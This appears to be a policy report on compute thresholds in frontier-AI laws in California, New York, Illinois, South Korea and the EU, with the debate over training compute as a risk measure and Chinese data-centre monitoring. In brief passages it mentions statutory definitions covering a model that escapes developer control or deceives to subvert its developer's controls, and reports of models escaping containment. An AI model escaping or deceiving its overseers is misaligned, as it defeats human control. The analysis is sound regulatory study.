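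The cost test added little to the compute test. At 40% utilisation, 10^26 operations take about 69 million GPU-hours on H100s. Even at the lowest bid India received in January 2025, about $1.70 an hour, those hours would cost roughly $120 million, so nearly every run above 10^26 would also have passed the cost test. As computing got cheaper, more runs above 10^26 would have failed it.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. He argued that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller specialised models might be just as dangerous. A year later he signed a successor, SB 53, which uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations.

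The main change was to the duties. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis written for legislators, calls the new bill "much narrower" and "very light-touch". Developers have to explain how they manage catastrophic risk, but the state does not set a maximum acceptable level of risk. Legislators had also softened the bill by dropping independent audits that would have started in 2030, cutting the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limiting several kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. Anthropic supported the resulting bill, while several technology trade groups opposed it or wanted further changes. Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047's threshold applies equally to SB 53, which he signed.

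### The laws as they now stand

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York and Illinois have since adopted its definitions almost word for word. The South Korean column below is less certain than the American columns, which follow the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the amended text of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315).

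| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | South Korea, AI Basic Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | More than 10^26 | At least 10^26, according to the draft decree |
| Does later fine-tuning count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Presumably, since the total is cumulative |
| Revenue test | Over $500 million a year, for the fuller duties | Same | Same | None |
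| Duties of every covered developer | Basic report at release; incident reports within 15 days | Basic report at release; incident reports within 72 hours | Basic report at release; incident reports within 72 hours | Manage risks, protect users, report to the ministry |
| Extra duties above the revenue line | Published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments | Same, plus registration and fees | Same, plus registration, fees and yearly audits | – |
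| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 30 million won (about $20,000), suspended until January 2027 |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027; framework and audits from 2028 | 22 January 2026 |

In all three states, the total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other material changes by the developer. A company that spends 8 × 10^25 operations on pre-training and another 3 × 10^25 on reinforcement learning therefore passes the threshold. Integer operations also count, so a developer can't avoid the law by switching to integer arithmetic.

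The state laws are otherwise much vaguer than the European Commission's guidelines. They do not mention synthetic data, so a developer could argue that the compute it used to generate such data doesn't count. They also have no equivalent of the European one-third rule for companies that modify someone else's model. In California and New York, a frontier developer is a person who has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations, which seems to exclude a firm that downloads a large open model and fine-tunes it with little compute. The Illinois definition omits the wording about the person's own use of compute. It probably means the same thing, but it gives a firm that modifies someone else's model slightly less certainty.

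### What developers have to do

The state laws address catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

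A large developer must publish a framework that describes how it tests for such risks, what it does about them, how it protects the model's parameters and how it decides on a release. The developer chooses what the framework says but must then follow it, and the Attorney General can seek a penalty if it doesn't. If it materially changes the framework, it must publish the new version within 30 days and justify the change. It must also send the state summaries, every three months by default, of any assessments of catastrophic risk from models it uses internally. This requirement covers models that the company has never released, which the European rules cover less clearly.

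The duty to report incidents is narrow. Theft of a model's parameters or loss of control of a model is a "critical safety incident" only if it causes death or injury. A model's deception counts even if nobody is hurt, but only if the model used it to subvert its developer's controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, and in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. So a model's escape from a test environment, as in the cases the European Commission has been asking about, might not have to be reported in any of the three states if the model didn't hurt or deceive anyone.

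New York's law was different at first. Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* explains that the version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 required developers to test whether a model posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm before deploying it. It also covered distilled models (smaller models trained on a frontier model or its outputs to reach similar capabilities) if the compute cost more than $5 million. Legislators replaced the whole text in early 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* reports that the amendment added California's revenue test and cut the maximum penalties from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million.

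New York's original Act had a clause on distillation, which is one of the easiest ways to get high capability out of modest training compute. The rewrite removed that clause. Companies now have a single definition across the states, which is simpler for them, but a distilled model that took 5 × 10^24 operations to train is outside all three state laws, however capable it is.

New York kept a registration scheme, under which large developers must file a statement of who owns them and whom to contact, and share the cost of the new office that administers the Act. Failing to file costs $1,000 a day. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act*, the state has opened its registration portal, and OpenAI and Anthropic are among the companies that must register by 1 January 2027. The Act exempts academic research at the state's accredited universities and the Empire AI consortium, New York's public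 computing programme. The exemption has little effect for now, since a university project would struggle to use even a hundredth of 10^26 operations.

Illinois requires independent audits, which California had dropped. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) identifies Illinois as the only one of the three states with this requirement. From 2028, a large developer must hire an outside auditor each year to check whether it complies with the Act's transparency rules and follows its own framework. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report. Auditors check compliance, so a developer that follows a weak framework could still pass.

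### What the revenue test does

The law uses compute to identify models and revenue to set the requirements for the companies that made them. It classifies a company as large if the company and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the previous calendar year. Counting affiliates prevents a corporation from avoiding this classification by placing its AI work in a subsidiary with no sales.

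The revenue test is easy to apply because revenue appears in a company's accounts and the company knows its status at the start of each year. It also spares smaller firms the costs of a safety team, quarterly summaries and auditors, which they might struggle to afford. But revenue is a poor measure of resources in an industry where investors fund years of research before there is anything to sell. A laboratory with $5 billion in the bank and no product counts as small. The legislature wrote in SB 53's findings that it wanted to avoid burdening "smaller companies behind the frontier", but the revenue test also spares small companies that have reached the frontier.

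Suppose a start-up with $80 million in revenue rents 100,000 H100s for 43 days and trains a model using 1.5 × 10^26 operations. The rental costs about $180 million at the Indian price, and the start-up's investors cover it.

In California, the developer has to publish a short report when it releases the model, listing a website, a way to make contact, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most companies already put this on a product page. The developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. It may not make misleading statements about catastrophic risk or stop its safety staff from reporting serious dangers. The law does not require it to have a safety framework or to assess the model for catastrophic risk.

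In Illinois, from January 2027, the same start-up publishes the same report but has 72 hours to report an incident to both the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General. It does not have to register, pay fees or hire an auditor.

The penalty clauses in both states, and in New York, name only large frontier developers. If a small developer like the start-up hides an incident, it breaks the law, but the Attorney General can't fine it under that clause. Prosecutors might try a general consumer-protection statute, since the new laws leave other laws in place. The most credible threat to small developers in California's Act may be a lawsuit by an employee. A safety employee who suffers retaliation for reporting a danger can sue a frontier developer of any size, and the court may award lawyers' fees if the employee wins.

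If the start-up reaches $600 million in revenue in 2028, it becomes a large developer on 1 January 2029, even though its model and risks are the same. It then needs a framework in both states, and the Illinois audit duty begins 90 days later.

### South Korea's safety track

Only one part of South Korea's AI Basic Act uses compute: the safety duties for "high-performance" AI. Jie (2026), in *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*, lists these duties alongside two other areas: high-impact AI, meaning systems used where mistakes could seriously harm people, and transparency for generative AI. The Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* points out that a system can be both high-impact and high-performance. Its operator then owes both sets of duties.

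South Korea's AI Basic Act leaves the threshold for high-performance AI to an enforcement decree. Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026) gives the threshold as at least 10^26 cumulative operations, citing the Ministry of Science and ICT's notice of the draft decree. Operators of systems above it may have to run a risk management plan and protect users throughout the system's life, and report to the ministry. The ministry considered the American figure when choosing its own. The South Korean figure must be a training total, although some English accounts, including the Stimson Center's, describe it as operations per second. That speed would require about 100 billion H100 chips.

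Sources disagree about whether the final decree contains the 10^26 threshold. *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management* (Yoo, 2025) reported in December 2025 that the ministry would finalise the decree largely as drafted. But Digital Policy Alert's *President signed Enforcement Decree of the Framework Act* says the decree signed on 21 January 2026 leaves out the drafted provisions on safety, transparency and enforcement. If so, no figure triggers the Act's safety duty. The International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the American government's advice to exporters, still tells companies with large-scale advanced AI to check that they comply before launching in Korea. This fits Yoo's account better, so the 10^26 threshold is probably in force.

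The European Union's duties for frontier AI had applied since August 2025, and California's law took effect three weeks before South Korea's. Jie reports officials' claim that South Korea is the first country to set safety requirements for frontier AI, which is true only in the narrow sense that the European Union and California are not countries.

Yoo reports that the South Korean ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but promised to halt fines temporarily. AlgeriaTech's *What the Law Actually Says*, a secondary source, puts the maximum fine at 30 million won per violation and the end of the halt at 22 January 2027. During the halt, the ministry can still inspect a company, order it to correct a problem or suspend a service that threatens safety. The power to suspend a service matters far more than the fine, since about $20,000 is negligible for a company that can afford 10^26 operations.

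### A definition instead of a presumption

In the European Union, passing 10^25 operations creates a presumption that a provider can try to rebut. In the American states, the threshold is part of the definition of a frontier model. A general-purpose model trained with 1.1 × 10^26 operations is a frontier model even if it performs badly, and its developer has no procedure to contest this. State officials cannot designate a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations as a frontier model, even if it outperforms every competitor.

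This makes the American rule easier to administer and predict, because nobody has to study benchmark results to decide which side of the line a model is on. The European rule can correct mistakes in both directions, but it leads to disputes over what counts as a highly capable model. In SB 53's findings, California's legislature acknowledged the American rule's weakness, writing that models from smaller companies, or from behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future and that more legislation may then be needed.

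The American threshold is also ten times higher than the European one, so a model such as Llama 3.1 405B exceeds only the European threshold. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* reports that only a handful of models exceed 10^26, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. A fixed threshold would therefore cover many more models within a few years, although the revenue test will limit how many companies have full duties.

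The states also learn less early on than the European Union does. California has no notification duty like the EU's, so nobody has to tell the state that a training run has begun or finished. A small developer that never releases its model may never have to report anything. New York and Illinois will at least have lists of the large developers.

### Who can change the number, and who can override it

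South Korea's government can change its threshold by amending the decree, without a vote in parliament. The states leave that decision to their legislatures. An earlier draft of SB 53 let California's Attorney General adjust the definition of a covered developer by regulation, but legislators removed that power. Instead, the state's Department of Technology must recommend changes every year. It must consider whether developers can tell before training if the law will apply to them, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. It must also align its recommendations with any federal definition, as far as is consistent with the Act's purposes.

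New York's office will start making recommendations in 2028 and the Illinois agency in 2029. New York's office can also write rules, including new reporting requirements, but the Act does not expressly let it change the 10^26 threshold.

In December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that get in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, so the agencies would have to persuade a court that federal law already displaces it. Congress could override the state laws. In July 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would create a uniform national standard. Shumaker's *Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI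 Governance* reports that the bill includes independent audits and incident reporting, with duties that depend on the developer's size. The federal government has also set up a voluntary scheme for frontier models. Crowell & Moring notes that the order creating it contains no compute figure and leaves that decision to the director of the National Security Agency.

California, New York and Illinois have prepared for a federal law by letting developers meet the states' incident-reporting rules through an approved federal standard that is at least as strict. New York also requires copies of the reports, and Illinois will accept only a federal standard that includes independent audits. Meanwhile, the states are going ahead with their own laws. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that New York's Attorney General announced an AI enforcement unit on 17 November 2026, six weeks before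 the Act takes effect. California's Department of Technology must deliver its first recommendations on the threshold by 1 January 2027, the day the New York and Illinois laws start to apply.

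## Is training compute still a good measure of risk?

The American threshold of 10^26 operations and the European one of 10^25 both date from 2023, when developers made models more capable mainly by pre-training larger ones on more text. Developers have since found other ways to improve models, some of which need little or no extra training compute.

### The case for counting operations

Heim (2024) gives the standard defence of thresholds in *(Training) Compute Thresholds*, which he and Leonie Koessler later turned into a joint paper. Heim, who also worked on the paper by Sastry and colleagues, starts from the correlation between compute and capability. More capable models can do more harm if someone misuses them or they behave unexpectedly. They also attract more users, who rely on them more heavily, so their faults affect more people. Heim concedes that the link from compute to risk is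 the most controversial part of his case.

His other arguments are practical. Companies plan expensive training runs carefully, so they know the total compute in advance and can tighten security before there is a model to steal. Compute is also easy to calculate. It is harder to game than a benchmark score, which a developer could hold down without making the model much less capable. With a given method, using less compute produces a weaker, less dangerous model.

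Compute thresholds are also meant to spare small developers, because training costs rise with compute. Reaching the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP costs about $12.5 million, not counting staff or experiments, if an H100 runs at 40% utilisation and costs $1.80 an hour, a price Heim calls optimistic. A well-funded start-up can afford that, so the threshold no longer separates small firms from large ones very well.

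Heim and *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* both describe a threshold as only a trigger for closer scrutiny, and leave harms from particular uses to other laws. By that standard, a threshold fails if it regularly misses models that deserve scrutiny or catches more models than officials can examine.

### Hooker's objection

The best-known reply is *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024) by Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the model developer Cohere. According to Ansari's summary in *Beyond Training* (2026), she argues that the relation between training compute and risk keeps changing, because better methods change how much compute a given ability needs, and that a model trained with more compute is not always more dangerous. Hooker also objects that thresholds ignore what people do with a model after training.

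Her evidence included small recent models that outperformed much larger, older ones. A defender of thresholds can accept this, since the models come from different years. Among models trained in the same year with similar methods, the one trained with more compute is still usually more capable.

Whether training compute is a good enough measure depends on what the threshold is for. A government may want to watch the leading models because new dangers tend to appear there first, and the threshold should then rise as the largest training runs grow. If it instead wants to find every model that can do a certain kind of harm, the threshold should fall as methods improve. Such a model, for example one that can help someone make a pathogen, is no safer after a competitor releases a better one.

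Some people who call the thresholds outdated may therefore want them raised, while others want them lowered. The AI Act's definition fits the first aim because it compares a model with the most advanced ones. The American state laws fit the second because they define catastrophic risk by a fixed amount of harm. But the AI Act and the state laws both set their thresholds at a fixed number of operations, which won't suit either aim for long.

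### How quickly a fixed number goes out of date

Suppose a capability took C₀ operations to train in 2023, and that efficiency improves by a factor of g each year. After t years it takes

C = C₀ / g^t

If training efficiency improves threefold each year, a capability that took 10^26 operations to train would take about 3.7 × 10^24 after three years. If it improves sixfold each year, the same capability would take about 4.6 × 10^23.

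| Efficiency gain per year | Compute needed after three years | 1,000 H100s would take | Years until it needs only 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | 1.7 × 10^25 | 500 days | 3.9 |
| 3 times | 3.7 × 10^24 | 107 days | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 4.6 × 10^23 | 13 days | 1.3 |

In 2023 the same 1,000 chips would have needed about eight years. The capability comes within reach of the UK's largest open award of public computing time after about three and a half years at the threefold rate, or just over two years at the sixfold rate.

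These rates are very uncertain. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues compared models from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved about every eight months. That is a 2.8-fold reduction each year, close to the threefold rate. But their 95% confidence interval for the halving time ran from 5 to 14 months, which means a yearly reduction of between 5.3-fold and 1.8-fold. At the slowest rate, reaching the capability would still take more compute than the European threshold after three years.

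These estimates are based on how well models predict text, which is a weak guide to how fast the compute needed for any particular dangerous skill falls. The data end before reinforcement learning became a major part of training, so the compute needed for maths and programming may well have fallen faster recently. But some improvements help mostly in very large training runs, so a developer with 1,000 chips would get less than the average gain.

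Heim is not convinced that thresholds must change as training becomes more efficient. A small developer can use a better method to reach last year's frontier, but the leading company can combine the same method with far more chips and move further ahead. If new dangers appear first at that company, a government that monitors it gets some warning before others catch up. The last column of the table gives a rough estimate of this warning time. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute is about two years behind at the threefold rate, and 15 months behind at the sixfold rate. That may be long enough to fix vulnerable software, but it is probably too short to prepare for a new biological threat.

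### Reinforcement learning and distillation

A more capable model may not need more training compute. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, outperformed GPT-4.5, released six months earlier, on most tests. Yet the research group Epoch AI judged that GPT-5 had probably used less training compute.

Epoch attributed the drop in training compute to reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics or code, and training strengthens whatever led to correct answers. Epoch argued that OpenAI got more improvement for its money by doing this with a smaller model than by pre-training another very large one. Reinforcement learning on the scale that suited GPT-4.5 would have taken more time and chips than OpenAI could spare. Epoch expected the drop to be temporary because developers would eventually want to scale up both kinds of training.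 OpenAI has not published the training compute of either model, so Epoch relied on indirect evidence.

The case supports Hooker's view of the relation between compute and capability, but it is weaker evidence against using thresholds as a filter. Both models were almost certainly trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, so the European rule would have picked out either one. The European and American rules also count compute used for reinforcement learning. However, reinforcement learning makes training compute harder for outsiders to estimate, because the 6ND formula leaves out the compute that a model uses to generate its attempts, and outsiders rarely know how many it made.

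A stronger example for Hooker comes from China. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, uses 37 billion parameters per token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens:

6 × (3.7 × 10^10) × (1.48 × 10^13) ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek then applied comparatively little reinforcement learning to produce R1. In DeepSeek's own tests, R1 roughly matched o1, OpenAI's leading public reasoning model at the time, on mathematics and programming. A model close to the frontier had apparently used about a third of the compute that triggers the European presumption. The European Commission could still have designated such a model individually if its powers had been in force.

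DeepSeek also tested distillation on a model with 32 billion parameters. It trained one copy through reinforcement learning and another on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help. The first copy solved 47% of a set of competition mathematics problems, and the second solved nearly 73%. Even if each example had 10,000 tokens, training on all of them once would take only about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP.

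Distillation is harder to account for in a compute threshold than reinforcement learning is. The student model gets much of the benefit of the teacher model's training, but the European rules leave that training out of the student's total, and the American state laws don't mention it. Counting all of the teacher's compute would create a different problem, because a tiny model that had learned a few skills from a frontier model would have a total above 10^26 operations. But distillation requires access to a capable teacher, so it spreads existing abilities more readily than it creates new ones.

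### Compute spent after training

A model can also do better if it gets more computation each time someone uses it. It may reason at greater length before it answers, or make many attempts and keep the best. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k independent attempts succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has about a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 50 attempts. If each attempt takes 20,000 tokens, a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B uses about 8 × 10^17 FLOP for all 50, none of which counts towards a training threshold. That is roughly a fifty-millionth of the compute Meta used to train Llama 3.1 405B.

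Making many attempts works only if someone can recognise the successful one. That is easy when a program is meant to break into a test computer, and much harder when a biological design takes months to test in a laboratory. Attempts are also rarely independent, because a model tends to repeat its mistakes. So more inference compute probably raises some risks, such as cyberattacks, much more than others.

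Ansari argues that capability is moving from training to use in two further ways. Developers surround models with software that lets them operate tools, keep notes and work through long tasks, and they compress models until they run on ordinary computers. He concludes that training compute no longer determines capability at the frontier. As an illustration, he suggests that a system that relies heavily on inference might need only 10^24 FLOP of training where an older design needed 10^26. He does not measure this hundredfold saving, so it is not evidence of a typical result. He also notes that researchers have described several ways to reach frontier capability while staying below a training threshold.

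Still, Ansari would keep thresholds as a first screen, which is close to Heim's position. He objects to using them alone. Even Erben and colleagues, whose defense of the European threshold he considers the most technically detailed, leave inference as an open problem.

Governments could add rules on how companies run their models. Ansari assesses twenty ways to do this and finds that fifteen already have a technical basis in commercial products. He made the ratings himself, and a second rater who checked seven agreed exactly on five. None of the twenty would be adequate against a state determined to evade them, and anyone who can fine-tune a model can remove the safeguards inside it. Monitoring individual requests also intrudes on users' privacy far more than recording the size of a training run.

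The European Union can partly address this problem by designating models below the threshold. The European Commission has indicated, in guidance it calls preliminary, that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive in such a designation. Officials can learn more about what a model can do in use from these features than from its training compute.

### A biological model below the line

Unlike the earlier examples, which are all language models, ESM3 is a model of proteins. The start-up EvolutionaryScale announced it in 2024. Its largest version has 98 billion parameters and took about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP to train, which is about a tenth of the European threshold and a hundredth of the American one. The developers used ESM3 to design a fluorescent protein that works in the laboratory and shares only 58% of its sequence with the closest known fluorescent protein.

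The glowing protein shows that a model of this size can produce working biological designs far from those already known. The protein is harmless, and the result does not show that ESM3 could design a toxin or a virus. But EvolutionaryScale evidently considered misuse possible, since it removed viral and toxin sequences from the training data of the small version it released openly.

Biden's executive order would have covered ESM3 through its separate threshold of 10^23 operations for biological models. Heim reports that one model already appeared to exceed that threshold in April 2024. The laws now in force would not cover ESM3 even if their thresholds were much lower, because it is not a general-purpose model. A compute threshold for biology would cover such models, but it would be a crude measure of risk, because the danger depends heavily on which organisms' sequences the developer includes,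 and leaving out viruses hardly changes the number of operations.

### How many models will pass

Growing budgets are pushing more models over the thresholds, even though some efficient models stay below them. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) cites Epoch AI data showing that about 30 publicly available models exceeded 10^25 FLOP in April 2025, and two exceeded 10^26. The paper also forecasts the totals for the end of 2028.

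| Threshold | April 2025 | End of 2028, median | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^25 FLOP | About 30 | 165 | 103 to 306 |
| 10^26 FLOP | 2 | 81 | 45 to 148 |

Kumar and Manning begin with the total computation available for AI. One published analysis puts its growth at a factor of 3.4 a year, while training compute in Epoch's database grew by a factor of 6.3 a year from 2017 to 2023. Kumar and Manning give the lower figure three times the weight of the higher one, for an average of about 4.1. They assume 40% of the total goes into training models for release in 2025 and 2026, and 30% into training models for release in 2027 and 2028, with the rest going to experiments and inference.

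Kumar and Manning next divide the training compute among models of different sizes. In 2023, about 90% of it went into models that used at least a tenth as much compute as the largest, Google's Gemini Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Nearly all the rest went into models that used between a hundredth and a tenth as much. They assume that this pattern continues. They also have to assume a share of the year's compute for the largest run. If it takes half, at most one other developer can match it, whereas at 5% there could be 20 runs of that size. They repeat the calculation with different values to get the intervals.

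Their database includes only notable models, such as highly cited or very expensive ones, so the medians are more likely to be too low than too high. But the pattern they extend comes from before developers put large amounts of compute into reinforcement learning. If more companies do what OpenAI apparently did with GPT-5, the same spending will produce fewer models above 10^26 than it once would have.

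The number of models that the AI Act covers may also differ from the forecast, because some developers sell only in China, some large models generate only video, and companies that heavily modify an existing model may add to the total. One company can release many models, so the AI Office will deal with fewer firms than models. Still, a rule meant for a handful of exceptional models would apply to well over a hundred.

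### Four ways to change the test

**Raising the threshold** is the easiest change to make and explain. Moving the European threshold to 10^26 would cut the median forecast for 2028 from 165 covered models to 81. But Crowell & Moring cites projections of about 30 models above 10^26 by 2027, as many as had passed 10^25 in 2025, so a tenfold increase would delay the growth in covered models by only about two years. It would also leave more small, capable models outside the rules.

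Regulators could instead account for better training methods by using "effective compute", which multiplies a run's operations by an estimate of how much more efficient training has become since a base year. But nobody knows the right multiplier. A run of 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP in 2026 equals 10^26 in 2023 terms if efficiency triples each year, and 8 × 10^26 if it grows sixfold each year. Two honest developers could therefore report totals that differ by a factor of eight for the same run.

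Article 51 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission change the training-compute threshold, and lists "increased hardware efficiency" among the possible reasons. Heim thinks this reason is misplaced, because better chips make an operation cheaper without changing what a model learns from it.

A law could cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run to date. Kumar and Manning expect this to catch a median of 14 to 16 new models a year through 2028, with a 90% interval of 6 to 35. That median is within the 10 to 20 models that Erben and colleagues recommend, and the number stays fairly stable without new legislation.

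But a developer would need to know how large its competitors' runs were, and companies increasingly keep these figures secret. A rival's bigger model could also suddenly release the developer from its duties, although the developer's own model would be no safer. A regulator could reduce the uncertainty by publishing a fixed number each year, but it would still release older models from regulation once other developers had trained bigger ones, even if the older models could still cause harm.

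*AI Act and Tech Neutrality* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, objects that compute thresholds depart from technological neutrality, the principle that a law should not depend on how a product achieves its effects. Testing what a model can do would fit that principle better and could catch distilled or biological models of any size.

Capability tests come only after training, and a model may fail one only because the testers did not find the right way to draw out the ability. Benchmarks also become useless once most models score near the maximum. Somebody still has to choose which of the thousands of available models to test, and training compute is one of the few cheap ways to do so. Capability tests therefore work better as a second stage than as a replacement for compute thresholds.

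Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan, writing for the Carnegie Endowment in 2025, proposed regulating whole companies, which the law could identify by their spending on AI research and development. The rules would then cover a company's small, efficient models and those it uses only internally, and nobody would have to calculate each model's training compute. The American revenue tests already do something similar, but only for companies whose models have passed the compute threshold.

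A spending test misses a small company with a dangerous model. A threshold low enough to include such companies also covers many firms that pose no unusual risk. A spending test also does little about a powerful open model once outsiders have downloaded it.

The next table applies each change to three of the models above. The results for the frontier rule assume that the largest run so far used 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The table does not account for the Commission's power to designate individual models.

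| Test | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-R1 | ESM3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current EU threshold, 10^25 | Covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Higher threshold, 10^26 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Within a factor of ten of the largest run | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| Capability tests | Depends on the pass mark | Probably covered when released | Only if the tests include biology |
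| Company spending | Covered, through Meta | Depends on the spending limit | Probably not covered |

A higher or moving threshold would keep compute as the only test, and neither would cover DeepSeek-R1 or ESM3. Both changes address the growing number of models above the threshold but leave out capable models below it. The strongest argument for either change therefore depends on a regulator that is also willing to designate smaller models one by one.

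### The European argument

Political pressure in Europe has mostly been to raise the threshold. Bertuzzi and Comte (2025) report in *EU threshold for AI models with 'systemic risk' needs reviewing, France urges* that in January 2025 France asked the Commission to update the threshold and the other criteria before the duties began that August. The request came in a paper on simplifying European regulation, which also called for more support for the continent's AI start-ups.

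*EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, 2025) reports that by July, France and Germany were pushing for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their companies. Experts including Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, also supported a revision, along with a mechanism for rebuttal. The Commission planned to brief governments that September and preferred to keep the question separate from its wider effort to simplify digital laws.

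In early 2026 the Commission drew up its priorities for carrying out the Act, which include a review of the compute threshold, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). *EU Commission sets out priorities for AI Act implementation* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports from the same internal document that the Commission gave lower priority to the criteria for designating individual models. If the Commission raises the threshold before it settles how to designate models below it, fewer models will face the presumption and developers will have little idea which of the others might still be covered.

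In April, four months before enforcement began, the Commission had still not committed to a new threshold, although experts and governments had urged it to update the existing one. Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, adds that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months. He sees a conflict between adapting to the technology and giving companies predictable rules.

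Bertin Martens of the think tank Bruegel renewed the criticism in September. He says in udn's *歐盟AI法規面臨競爭與企業出走壓力 智庫籲重審標準* that he expects hundreds of models to pass the threshold in the coming years and that nobody knows how the AI Office will supervise them. He also reports that some leading European start-ups now train their models in the United States, partly to avoid legal uncertainty. The threshold still applies to a model trained abroad if the company sells it in Europe.

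The Commission's new scientific panel could supply the expertise for a revision, but it has had more urgent work. Since October it has contributed to the AI Office's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about models that escaped containment. At its meeting on 23 November 2026 it discussed evaluations, cyber risk, manipulation, weapons and loss of control, according to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*. Neither that account nor Uuk's summary of a meeting of national governments' representatives five days earlier mentions the threshold. At the start of December, a company planning to train a model for the European market apparently still had to work with the 10^25 threshold.

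## What can each approach see, and who can check it?

When a company notifies the European Commission that a model has passed 10^25 FLOP, officials learn the size of one training run. The operator of a Chinese monitoring platform learns how many chips a data centre has and how busy they are, but usually not which model they are training. Neither record on its own shows who is training what, and where. In both cases, officials get most of the figures from the companies they want to check.

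### What Chinese data centres report

Two of the draft national standards that SESEC lists, one on the monitoring interface and one on the platform itself, should specify what data China's national platform collects. Neither text could be found, so it is unclear which data fields the platform collects, or whether any of them identifies the user or the kind of job.

China's plan for the regional and sector nodes, *国家算力互联互通节点建设方案*, only outlines the monitoring. A system in each region gathers "business information" in real time from data centres, trading platforms, the dispatch system and applications running on rented chips, and sends it to the national node. That term could mean a customer's name and purpose, or just the amount of capacity sold.

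Some cities have been more specific. Xiamen's *厦门市算力调度服务平台统一接口文档* (2025), a technical specification, sets out the reporting format for data centres that connect to the city's scheduling platform.

| Subject | What the data centre sends | How often |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Identifier, brand, model and rated speed of every AI chip | Daily |
| Customers | Company name, official registration number and industry | Daily |
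| Capacity rented | Each customer's total, split into domestic and Nvidia chips | Daily |
| Load | How heavily each customer uses the chips, memory and network | 24 hourly readings, sent daily |
| Contracts | Price, dates, field of use, a description and the contract itself | Not specified |

Xiamen therefore knows who rents the chips but much less about what they do with them. The field of use is one of 13 codes, such as transport, medicine or finance, and no code separates training from inference. A data centre could write "training a language model" in the description, but the format doesn't require it. The format also has no field for energy use.

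Other places may collect less. A 2026 notice from Shanghai's data bureau and telecom regulator requires suppliers that join the city's platforms to report the type and scale of their computing resources. Governments can also learn who the users are through subsidies. Jiangxi province's rules for compute vouchers, *江西省算力券（数据券）管理办法*, limit eligibility to registered companies, research institutes and universities, which redeem the vouchers through the provincial scheduling platform.

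An analyst could guess the kind of job from the hourly load, because a training run keeps chips busy day and night, while a chatbot's load follows its users' waking hours. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, cites software that identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten model designs, using signals such as power draw, network traffic and memory use. Even that accuracy would produce many false alarms where training is rare. If 100 of 10,000 jobs are training runs and the software is right about 95% of each kind, it finds 95 of the runs and wrongly flags 495 other jobs. Nobody has systematically tested the software on customers who try to disguise their work.

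Xiamen's records are better at ruling out a very large training run. A customer that rents 1,000 PFLOPS for 30 days can perform at most

10^18 × 30 × 86,400 ≈ 2.6 × 10^24 operations

which is about a quarter of the European threshold. But the same customer may be renting chips in other cities, so officials would have to add up its records across the country. The registration number would make that fairly easy if every platform collected it.

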